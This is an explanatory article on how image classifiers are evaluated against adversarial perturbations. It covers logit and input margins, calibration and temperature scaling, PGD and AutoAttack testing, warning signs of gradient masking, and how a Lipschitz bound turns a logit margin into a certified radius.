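# Robustness of image classifiers to adversarial perturbation through larger margins and calibrated confidence

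## What are adversarial perturbations, margins and calibrated confidence?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with constants, called weights, that are tuned by training on labelled pictures. These networks do well on ordinary photographs, but a person who knows a network's weights can usually make it return a wrong label by altering a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice. Researchers call the alteration an adversarial perturbation and the altered picture an adversarial example. Since about 2013 they have proposed many defences. One family tries to widen the gap between classes so that a small change cannot move an image across it. Another trains the network to report lower confidence in its answer when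 someone has tampered with the image.

### From pixels to an answer

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so a network receives 3,072 numbers per image. For example, in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained on 45,000 of the images, tuned settings on 5,000 and tested on 10,000.

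Suppose the image shows a cat. The bulk of the network, the feature extractor, turns the 3,072 numbers into a shorter list, commonly a few hundred long, called the feature vector $h(x)$. A last layer then computes one raw score per class, the logit, as a weighted sum of the features: $z_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$ for class $k$. Say the cat logit comes out at 5, the dog logit at 3 and the other eight at 0. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

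$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Here "cat" gets 0.84, "dog" 0.11 and each remaining class a little under 0.006. The network's answer is the class with the highest logit, which is also the class with the highest probability. That probability is the network's confidence. It depends on how far apart the logits are, so it can change while the answer stays the same.

### How large a perturbation may be

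*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example as an input $x'$ that is close to an image $x$ with true label $y$, but that the network does not classify as $y$. Researchers measure closeness with a norm, a rule that turns the list of changes $\delta = x' - x$ into a single size. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value. The l2 norm is the straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest size that a test allows.

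The most common perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the l-infinity norm. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and programs usually divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, therefore lets an attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on the original scale. For example, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. A value of 250 can rise only to 255, because attacks clip altered values to the valid range, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains.

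An attacker can change all 3,072 values by this amount at once, which gives a perturbation with an l2 length of about 1.74. An l2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of half the full range to one colour value if the others stay fixed, or a change of only about 2.3 steps in 255 to every value. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret unless its norm and budget are reported with it.

Finding a harmful perturbation can take little computation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, proposed a one-step method called the fast gradient sign method. Training uses a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly, and calculates how the loss changes with each weight. The same calculus shows how the loss changes with each pixel value. The method computes this gradient once and moves every pixel value by $\epsilon$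 in whichever direction raises the loss. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the 2014 paper's best-known result, a photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after a change invisible to the eye. The 2014 paper also reported that a maxout network, an early deep design, misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images with an average confidence of 97.6% on those mistakes, so its confidence gave no warning of the errors.

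### Training against perturbations

The usual training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the true class. For the cat above it is 0.17; had the network given "cat" a probability of 0.01, it would be 4.6. Ordinary training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the average loss small on the training images as they are. Adversarial training makes it small on the worst images within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the objective the form that later work has kept:

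$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximization finds an attack on the current network, and the outer minimization trains the network to resist it. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small gradient-sign steps from a random starting point and projects the result back into the perturbation budget after each one. They trained their CIFAR-10 network against attacks of seven such steps.

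Adversarial training made the network more robust but lowered its clean accuracy (the share of unperturbed test images that it classifies correctly). The same wide network reached 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 45.8%, which is the share of test images that it still classified correctly under the strongest perturbation the test found. Any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one, because a better test may find perturbations that this one missed.

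Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from a simple piece of bookkeeping. A classifier can fail on an image under attack for two reasons: it was wrong already, or it was right but the image lies within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary, the surface where the answer changes. Robust error is therefore the sum of ordinary error and what they call boundary error. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

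$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E} \Big[ L(f(x), y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} L(f(x), f(x')) \Big]$$

The left-hand term rewards accuracy on clean images. The right-hand term penalises disagreement between the prediction on the clean image and the prediction on its worst neighbour, without using the true label. Reducing that disagreement moves the boundary away from the images. The weight $1/\lambda$ sets how much the right-hand term counts relative to the left. With a mid-sized network (a ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, Zhang and colleagues measured 91.3% clean and 26.5% robust accuracy at a weight of 0.1, 87.0% and 44.7% at 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% at 5. Most of the gain in robustness comes from raising the weight from 0.1 to 1, and each point gained after that loses more clean accuracy. A larger network reached 56.6% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with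 47.0% for the model of Mądry and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues constructed a case where accuracy must fall when robustness rises. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates in strips of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that learns every strip makes no errors on unperturbed inputs but fails on every input under attack, while one that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time with or without an attack. Photographs of cats and trucks are presumably not interleaved so finely, so the example proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict but does not show how much of the conflict is unavoidable on real images.

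Both methods require a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training. Partly for this reason, researchers have kept looking for less demanding methods based on margins or confidence, and many of them test on images only 32 pixels wide.

### Three quantities called "margin"

The term "margin" comes from support vector machines, which place their decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. In deep networks, it now has at least three meanings.

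The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, so it is negative when the network is wrong. For the cat, it is 5 − 3 = 2. Feature separation is the distance between the groups of feature vectors that different classes form. The input margin is the distance from the image to the nearest point where the network's answer changes. Only the input margin, measured in the same norm as the budget, determines whether an attacker can succeed. If it exceeds $\epsilon$, no perturbation within the budget changes the answer.

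A two-class example shows how much they can diverge. Let an "image" be a single grey value $x$ between 0 and 1, and let the classifier output "light" above 0.5 and "dark" below. It computes one feature, $h = s(x - 0.5)$, where $s$ is a steepness set by training. It then computes the logits $a h$ for "light" and $-a h$ for "dark", where $a$ is the weight of the last layer. The example uses one light image and one dark image, placed symmetrically about 0.5, and the table gives the figures for the light one.

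| Images | Steepness $s$ | Last-layer weight $a$ | Feature separation | Logit margin | Confidence | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 and 0.52 | 100 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.48 and 0.52 | 100 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 and 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

With $s = 100$ and $a = 1$, every measure looks excellent except the input margin, which is smaller than the budget of 8/255, so a permitted perturbation can change the predicted class. Reducing $a$ to 0.01 shrinks the logit margin sharply but leaves the features and the decision boundary unchanged. The classifier with modest logits and modest separation is the robust one, because its input margin is almost thirteen times the budget.

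The same thing holds for any linear classifier. If the sign of the score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ gives the answer, the input margin in the l2 norm is $|f(x)| / \|w\|$ (Guo and Zhang, 2021, *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning*). Doubling $w$ and $b$ doubles every score but does not move the boundary. Deep networks are more complicated because their layers stretch some directions and compress others. Guo and Zhang conclude that enlarging a margin in the feature or output space does not necessarily enlarge it in the space of images. Connecting the two requires a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much the network's output can change per unit of change in its input.

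The logit margin can still be useful. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, compared logit margins with estimated input margins over the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, in a range of networks already trained for robustness. Exact input margins are infeasible to compute for deep networks, so they used the distance to the closest adversarial example that an attack could find. In most of these networks the two margins ranked the images in much the same order, with rank correlations as high as 0.86. The correlation was markedly weaker in two networks, both trained with methods designed to enlarge the input margin. The finding applies to ranking images within a single network, and does not justify comparing logit margins between networks or expecting that raising them will raise input margins. In a network with no robustness, every image lies close to the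 boundary, so there is little difference in input margin to rank.

### Confidence, calibration and temperature

A confidence of 0.8 is useful if about 80 of every 100 answers given with that confidence are right. Guo and colleagues call a classifier perfectly calibrated when this holds at every level: among answers with confidence $p$, the share that is correct equals $p$. With finitely many images one can only approximate the check, by sorting the answers into $M$ bins of equal width according to confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by how many of the $n$ images fall into each bin $B_m$:

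$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \big|$$

Suppose a classifier labels 100 images, which are split into two bins at a confidence of 0.5. The lower bin holds 20 images with an average confidence of 0.40, and the classifier gets ten of them right, an accuracy of 0.50. The upper bin holds 80 images with an average confidence of 0.95, and it gets 72 right, an accuracy of 0.90. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.06. Without absolute values, the underconfidence in the lower bin would partly cancel the overconfidence in the upper bin, leaving only the 0.02 difference between the overall average confidence of 0.84 and the overall accuracy of 0.82.

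A classifier can have a low ECE and still be inaccurate. On a test set with equal numbers of images from ten classes, a classifier that always answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.1 has an ECE of zero. ECE also depends on the images used to measure it, so good calibration on clean photographs does not guarantee good calibration on perturbed ones.

Conventionally trained networks tend to be overconfident. Guo and colleagues offered a plausible explanation: once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can lower the cross-entropy further only by raising its confidence, and a large network has the capacity to do so. They found an ECE of 4.6% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and 16.5% for the same design on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in a hundred classes.

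Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit of the trained network by a single temperature $T$ before applying softmax. The $T$ used is the one that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out images. With $T = 2$, the cat's logits become 2.5, 1.5 and eight zeros, and its probability drops from 0.84 to 0.49 while the dog's rises from 0.11 to 0.18. With $T = 0.5$, the cat's probability is 0.98. As $T$ grows, all ten probabilities approach 0.1. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network to 0.8% on CIFAR-10 and 1.3% on CIFAR-100.

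The answer remains "cat" at every temperature because dividing the logits by a positive number cannot change their order. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits with this property. They also proved that raising the temperature always increases the entropy of the probabilities, a standard measure of uncertainty. These properties make temperature scaling convenient for calibration, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses it to compare networks after removing differences in their overall confidence.

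Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ preserves their order for every input, including perturbed images, so the decision boundary and every image's input margin stay the same. The logit margins do change, halving at $T = 2$ and doubling at $T = 0.5$. A network can therefore gain large logit margins or cautious probabilities without any image becoming harder to attack. Rescaling can also make a network look more robust than it is by removing the signal that gradient-based attacks need, a failure known as gradient masking.

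### Two hopes

Researchers build margin-based defences in the hope that wider margins make a classifier's answer harder to flip. This is true by definition for the input margin, but that margin is difficult to enlarge. For logit margins and feature separation, it depends on the conjecture that training the model to spread the classes out also moves the decision boundary farther from the inputs. The grey-value example shows that this conjecture can fail, though the correlations that Ngnawé and colleagues measured suggest that it doesn't always.

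Confidence-based defences aim to make the network unsure when a perturbation flips its answer, so that a user can set the doubtful cases aside. Results on clean images partly support this approach. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, sorted test images into ten equal groups by the size of the perturbation needed to flip the network's answer. Confidence was lower in the groups that were easier to flip, but accuracy was lower still. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, overconfidence was generally worst among the images nearest the decision boundary.

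Calibration alone is also not enough to detect a flipped answer. Flipped answers must have visibly lower confidence than correct ones, even when the attacker knows that the user is checking confidence. Such an attacker can move the image further past the decision boundary, beyond the region where the network's confidence is low. Tramèr and colleagues describe a suitable attack, which they found effective against many defences that try to detect adversarial examples. The attacker chooses a real image of another class and perturbs the original until its internal features match those of the chosen image. If the features match closely at the last layer, the logits do too, and the network is about as confident in the wrong answer as it is in its answer for the real image. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen published defences of various kinds and reduced the accuracy of each to well below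 what its designers had claimed, although almost all had already been tested against attacks meant to be tailored to them.

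## How is robustness tested, and how can a classifier's confidence mislead the test?

A classifier's true robust accuracy is the share of images that it labels correctly and that have no adversarial example within the perturbation budget. One adversarial example proves that an image fails, but proving that it passes requires ruling out every permitted perturbation. At a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, which gives roughly $10^{3780}$ versions of the image, too many to check one by one. Testers instead run an attack, which searches for a harmful perturbation, and count the image as robust if the search fails. For the images tested, measured robust accuracy can therefore be too high but never too low, and adding another attack can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

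A weaker attack can greatly overstate robust accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack but 42.43% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, for networks trained in the same way. Small savings in computation can also affect the result. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cut the steps per attack from 100 to 40 and left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and its robust accuracies were about half a percentage point above those on the public leaderboard.

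### Projected gradient descent, step by step

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues used for training, is also the most common robustness test. With an l-infinity budget, it works as follows.

1. Add a random amount between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to each colour value.
2. Run the network on the current image and compute the loss for the true label, usually the cross-entropy.
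3. Work backwards through the network to get the gradient, which shows for each colour value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
4. Move every colour value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Pull back any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original or has left the valid range.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

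In symbols, steps 2 to 5 are

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big)$$

Suppose a pixel has a red value of 120 on the scale from 0 to 255, and the attack has a budget of 8 and a step of 2. If the random start puts the value at 125 and the gradient is positive for three steps, the first step raises it to 127. The second raises it to 129, which clipping reduces to 128, the most the budget allows. The value stays at 128 until the gradient changes sign. The attack updates the other 3,071 values at the same time, and it succeeds if the network misclassifies the resulting image.

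The outcome of a PGD attack depends on the step size, the number of steps and the loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so a 1,000-step attack is not necessarily a stronger test than a 50-step one. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of $2\epsilon$, wide enough to cross the whole permitted range. At scheduled checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent moves raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and then resumes from the best image found so far. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six ordinary PGD variants on 32 of 43 networks. Most of the exceptions were networks with misleading gradients.

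### How high confidence removes the gradient

To see how a gradient can mislead, write the cross-entropy in terms of the logits. Since $p_y = e^{z_y} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$,

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiate with respect to one logit $z_k$. The second term gives $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_k$. The first term gives $-1$ if $k$ is the true class and 0 otherwise. Let $t$ be the one-hot label, a list with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. Then

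$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - t_k, \qquad \nabla_x L = \sum_k (p_k - t_k)\, \nabla_x z_k$$

The second formula follows from the chain rule. PGD's gradient is a sum of the logits' gradients, weighted by the probabilities minus the one-hot label. For the cat image with logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for the rest, the weights are −0.16 for cat, +0.11 for dog and just under +0.006 for each of the others. PGD lowers the cat logit and raises the dog logit much more than the others, which is a sensible way to attack this image.

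Suppose there are two classes, with a logit of 0 for the true class and −200 for the wrong one. The wrong class's probability is $e^{-200}$, about $1.4 \times 10^{-87}$. Networks usually run in single-precision arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds this probability to zero and the true class's probability to one. Both weights are then exactly zero, and so is the gradient for every pixel. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it can still move the image when the gradient is very small, but not when it is zero.

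The image may still be easy to misclassify. The earlier grey-value classifier outputs "light" above 0.5, with steepness $s = 100$. Raising its last-layer weight $a$ to 50 gives an image at 0.52 the logits 100 and −100. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so this is the same case as 0 and −200. The image lies 0.02 from the decision boundary, within a budget of 8/255, but PGD started from the image itself cannot reach the boundary. With a single pixel, a random start might land near the boundary by chance, but with 3,072 colour values this seldom happens because the random changes mostly cancel out.

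Croce and Hein showed the effect on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. The gradient was zero for nearly every colour value, and 100 steps of PGD had almost no effect. Croce and Hein then divided the logits by constants of up to 1,000, which doesn't change the network's predictions, and robust accuracy under the same attack was much lower. This kind of saturation also protected defensive distillation, an early defence that trained networks on softened labels, from the gradient attacks of the time.

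### How low confidence disturbs the search

Very flat probabilities cause a different problem. If the cat image's logits are divided by 100, the ten probabilities lie between 0.099 and 0.104, and the weights in the gradient are −0.90 for cat, +0.102 for dog and +0.099 for each other class. The dog logit had twenty times the weight of the truck logit before the division, but now their weights are almost equal. PGD therefore raises all nine competing logits together, although only one of them needs to overtake the cat logit.

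Cross-entropy is an imperfect measure of an attack's success, because a correctly classified image can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. Suppose one perturbation of a cat image gives "cat" a probability of 0.30 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes. The classifier is still right, with a loss of 1.20. A second perturbation gives "cat" 0.45 and "dog" 0.55, so the classifier is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that keeps the image with the highest loss would discard the one that worked. Tramèr and colleagues call such losses inconsistent. They found that in many published evaluations even a perfect optimiser could have failed, because the input that maximised the chosen loss was not an adversarial example.

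Miscalibration also weakens attacks that use only the classifier's probabilities. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, deliberately miscalibrated text classifiers, so their figures do not carry over directly to images. In their main experiment, a language model labelled film reviews, and four standard attacks replaced words or altered characters to change the label. Raina and colleagues divided the logits by a very small or very large temperature, which did not change the predicted label for any input. They then let an attacker reset the temperature while searching for altered reviews, and tested those reviews on the miscalibrated classifier. The table gives accuracy under attack, in percent.

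| Classifier under attack | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Overconfident | 37.7 | 54.4 | 59.3 | 65.6 |
| Overconfident, attacker recalibrates | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| Underconfident | 31.2 | 21.0 | 25.2 | 32.2 |
| Underconfident, attacker searches for the best temperature | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.9 | 22.0 |

Overconfidence made the classifier look up to three times as robust, but ordinary recalibration on clean reviews removed nearly all of the gain. Underconfidence had a smaller and less consistent effect, adding nothing to apparent robustness against one attack and twelve points against another. The underconfident classifier's average confidence was 50.00007% with two classes, so any change an attacker might look for was tiny. Recalibration on clean data did not fix this, and the attacker had to search for the temperature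 that did the most damage.

A classifier's overconfidence can mislead a robustness test without anyone intending it. Raina and colleagues traced extreme overconfidence in one published training method to a step that rescales gradients during training. The method scored 61.1% under the PWWS attack, but 23.1% once the attacker recalibrated the model. They recommend a temperature search in every robustness evaluation, which takes little extra work and would have shown that the apparent gains in their study were illusory.

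One of their results still held after recalibration. Training with the logits divided by 200 forces a network to spread its logits further apart to fit the labels. This raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 21.4% to 31.5% and lowered clean accuracy by one point. The evidence comes from the same four ready-made attacks, none designed against the method, so it is promising at most.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

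Instead of searching for a good temperature, a tester can use a loss that does not depend on it. An obvious candidate is the negative of the logit margin. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced it for this purpose in 2017. It turns positive exactly when the answer is wrong, and it bypasses softmax. But it still grows and shrinks with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle cause numerical trouble again. Croce and Hein therefore divided it by another difference between logits, which gives the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

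$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the cat image, the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 0) = −0.4. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −(500 − 300)/(500 − 0), which is still −0.4. But the cross-entropy drops from 0.17 to zero in computer arithmetic, because cat's logit is now 200 above dog's, the same gap as in the two-class example. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the DLR loss either. With 7 added to the original logits, it is −(12 − 10)/(12 − 7) = −0.4. If an attack lowers cat's logit from 5 to 3 and raises dog's from 3 to 5, the loss becomes +0.4.

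The denominator also makes an attack that maximises the loss concentrate on one wrong class. While the classifier is still correct, the loss lies between −1 and 0, and it approaches 0 when the second-highest logit approaches the true class's logit and the third-highest stays well below both. The formula needs at least three classes. A targeted version, which aims at one chosen wrong class, uses the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits in the denominator and needs at least four.

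In tests on networks trained for l-infinity robustness, attacks using the plain margin loss and the DLR loss left similar robust accuracy on most networks. The advantage of DLR is that when it is the weaker attack, the gap is smaller. DLR never left robust accuracy more than 5 points higher than the margin loss did, while the margin loss left it up to 21 points higher than DLR did.

### AutoAttack

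Croce and Hein wanted a test that needs no tuning by the person who runs it, since people testing their own defence have little reason to tune an attack hard. A checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 already told researchers to use adaptive and varied attacks and to verify that the attacks had converged, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises it. Croce and Hein found that even papers which tried to follow the checklist could overestimate robustness. Their answer was AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings:

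- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. At each step it treats the decision boundary as if it were flat and moves towards it, again for nine target classes.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients and may query the network 5,000 times per image.

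The classifier counts as failing on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. Combining the attacks matters because those with similar overall success often succeed on different images, and because some of them do much worse than the others on certain networks. Across the networks that Croce and Hein tested, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind the best attack, Square Attack up to 70, and FAB up to 59. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss was always less than 12 points behind.

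AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of 49 deterministic networks from recent conference papers. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. For the remaining network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and much more computation. Methods that push classes apart in feature space, such as the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss and prototype conformity loss, had some of the largest drops.

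Three of the CIFAR-10 networks show what the separate attacks can reveal. The figures are percentages at a budget of 8/255 for the first network and 0.031 (almost the same) for the other two.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
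| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues is the usual baseline for this field, and other methods at this budget should be compared with its robust accuracy of 44.04%. The three gradient-based attacks on it give results within half a point of each other. The attack without gradients is weaker, as expected, because it has less information. Cross-entropy is saturated on the Atzmon network, so Auto-PGD with that loss barely lowers its accuracy, while the other attacks lower it more. The published figure was nearly correct because the network's designers had not relied on cross-entropy alone.

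The Xiao network, published in 2020, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero. A small change to the image can change which values are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient is little help in finding a misclassification. FAB, a gradient-based attack, failed on every image that the network classified correctly. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did better than all three gradient-based attacks.

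### Where the best networks stand

The public leaderboard RobustBench collects networks tested with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys the leaderboard's 186 robust networks and reports that the best one on CIFAR-10 reaches 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255, with 93.6% clean accuracy. The average CIFAR-10 entry at this budget reaches 53.44% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes, the best network reaches 62.12% robust accuracy at the smaller budget of 4/255, with 78.80% clean accuracy. Both of the best networks come from Amini and colleagues (2024), who modify a robust network after training by making its features sparser.

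The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, so these figures may no longer be the best achieved. A new method that reaches 50% on CIFAR-10 is above the 2017 baseline but far below the leading networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that nearly all networks without adversarial training fall below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Progress has been slower with more classes. On CIFAR-100, the best entry at 8/255 has 75.13% clean accuracy and 44.78% robust accuracy. That robust accuracy is about the same as the baseline of Mądry and colleagues achieves with ten classes.

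### Is AutoAttack enough?

Researchers often treat a good AutoAttack score as proof that gradient masking is absent. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that masked gradients are unlikely to have inflated its results because AutoAttack includes Square Attack. This inference is reasonable for a variant of adversarial training but weak in general. The baseline network's accuracy is 53.10% under Square Attack alone, nine points higher than under the full set of attacks. A defence that disabled the three gradient-based attacks could therefore gain that much without being more robust.

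For conventional networks, AutoAttack seems to overestimate robustness only slightly. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) wrote a program that builds a set of attacks, adding at each stage the attack that succeeds on the most additional images per step of computation. The resulting set beat the best known evaluation for 29 of 45 leading defences on RobustBench. AutoAttack therefore misses some adversarial examples even in the networks it suits best. But the gains on CIFAR-10 were tiny. Robust accuracy for the top network fell from 66.58% to 66.53%, a difference of five images in 10,000.

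A network with random components can give different answers to the same image, so Croce and Hein had to change their attacks for three of their nine test cases. In those three, they averaged 20 gradients at each point and left out FAB, because it returns images so close to the boundary that a little randomness undoes the change. Randomness had little influence in the other six, so they searched with the ordinary attacks. Robust accuracy dropped by more than 10 points in seven of the nine cases. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. RobustBench likewise asks for adaptive evaluations in addition to AutoAttack, partly because designers might otherwise tune their defences to it.

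The strongest case for adaptive evaluation comes from the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented in 2020. The share of new defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, yet these thirteen still failed. Many of the designers had reused an attack built against an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. They looked for the one or two components on which a defence depended, chose a loss that rises only when the attack gets stronger, and optimised it. In some cases a gradient-free attack optimised the loss better than a gradient-based one.

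No single attack would have defeated all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive evaluation cannot be automated. That is hard to prove from thirteen cases, which they chose to illustrate different ideas rather than at random. But they made the selection before they knew the results, and the designers of twelve of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked. The designers of the thirteenth did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues claim only that the published tests had not established the value of the underlying ideas, not that the ideas are worthless.

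They also found that combining adversarial training with many of the defences gave less robustness than adversarial training alone. Training against a weak attack exposes the network only to perturbations that are easy to resist. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports the extreme case, in which networks trained only against the one-step fast gradient sign method at 8/255 had 84.89% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

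### Warning signs of gradient masking

Gradient masking usually leaves traces, because an attack that has more information, more steps or a larger budget should do at least as well as one that has less. The following results suggest that the gradient is misleading the test:

- An attack without gradients, or even random guessing, succeeds on images where gradient-based attacks fail. The Xiao network is an example.
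- A single gradient step does more damage than many small ones.
- Robust accuracy stays high as the budget grows. At 128/255 an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey, so no classifier can exceed 10% on ten equally common classes.
- Measured robust accuracy changes when the tester rescales the logits.
- Many entries of the gradient are exactly zero.
- Two reasonable losses give very different results on the same network, as cross-entropy and DLR do on the Atzmon network.

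Several of these checks take minutes, and a paper that reports robustness from a margin or confidence method without them deserves little trust. Passing them all does not prove robustness, because an attack with an accurate gradient can still fail if the loss it maximizes is highest at a correctly classified image.

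## When does a margin guarantee that a perturbation cannot change the answer?

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the classifier's answer for a given image. A logit margin can provide this proof if we also know how sensitive the network is to its input. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate. True robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy measured under attack.

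### From a gap to a radius

Take the cat image and let $g(x) = z_{\text{cat}}(x) - z_{\text{dog}}(x)$ be the gap between two logits. Suppose that this gap changes by at most $K$ per unit of change in the image. Then for every perturbation $\delta$

$$|g(x+\delta) - g(x)| \le K\|\delta\|, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g(x+\delta) \ge g(x) - K\|\delta\|$$

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the worst case, in which the gap shrinks by the full permitted amount. It is positive when $\|\delta\| < g(x)/K$, so no perturbation this small can raise the score for "dog" above the score for "cat".

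With a gap of 4 and $K = 8$, the guaranteed radius is 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.3 can reduce the gap by at most 2.4, which leaves at least 1.6. Multiplying all the logits by ten raises the gap to 40, but it also raises $K$ to 80, so the radius is still 0.5. A wider gap increases the radius only if $K$ grows by a smaller factor than the gap does.

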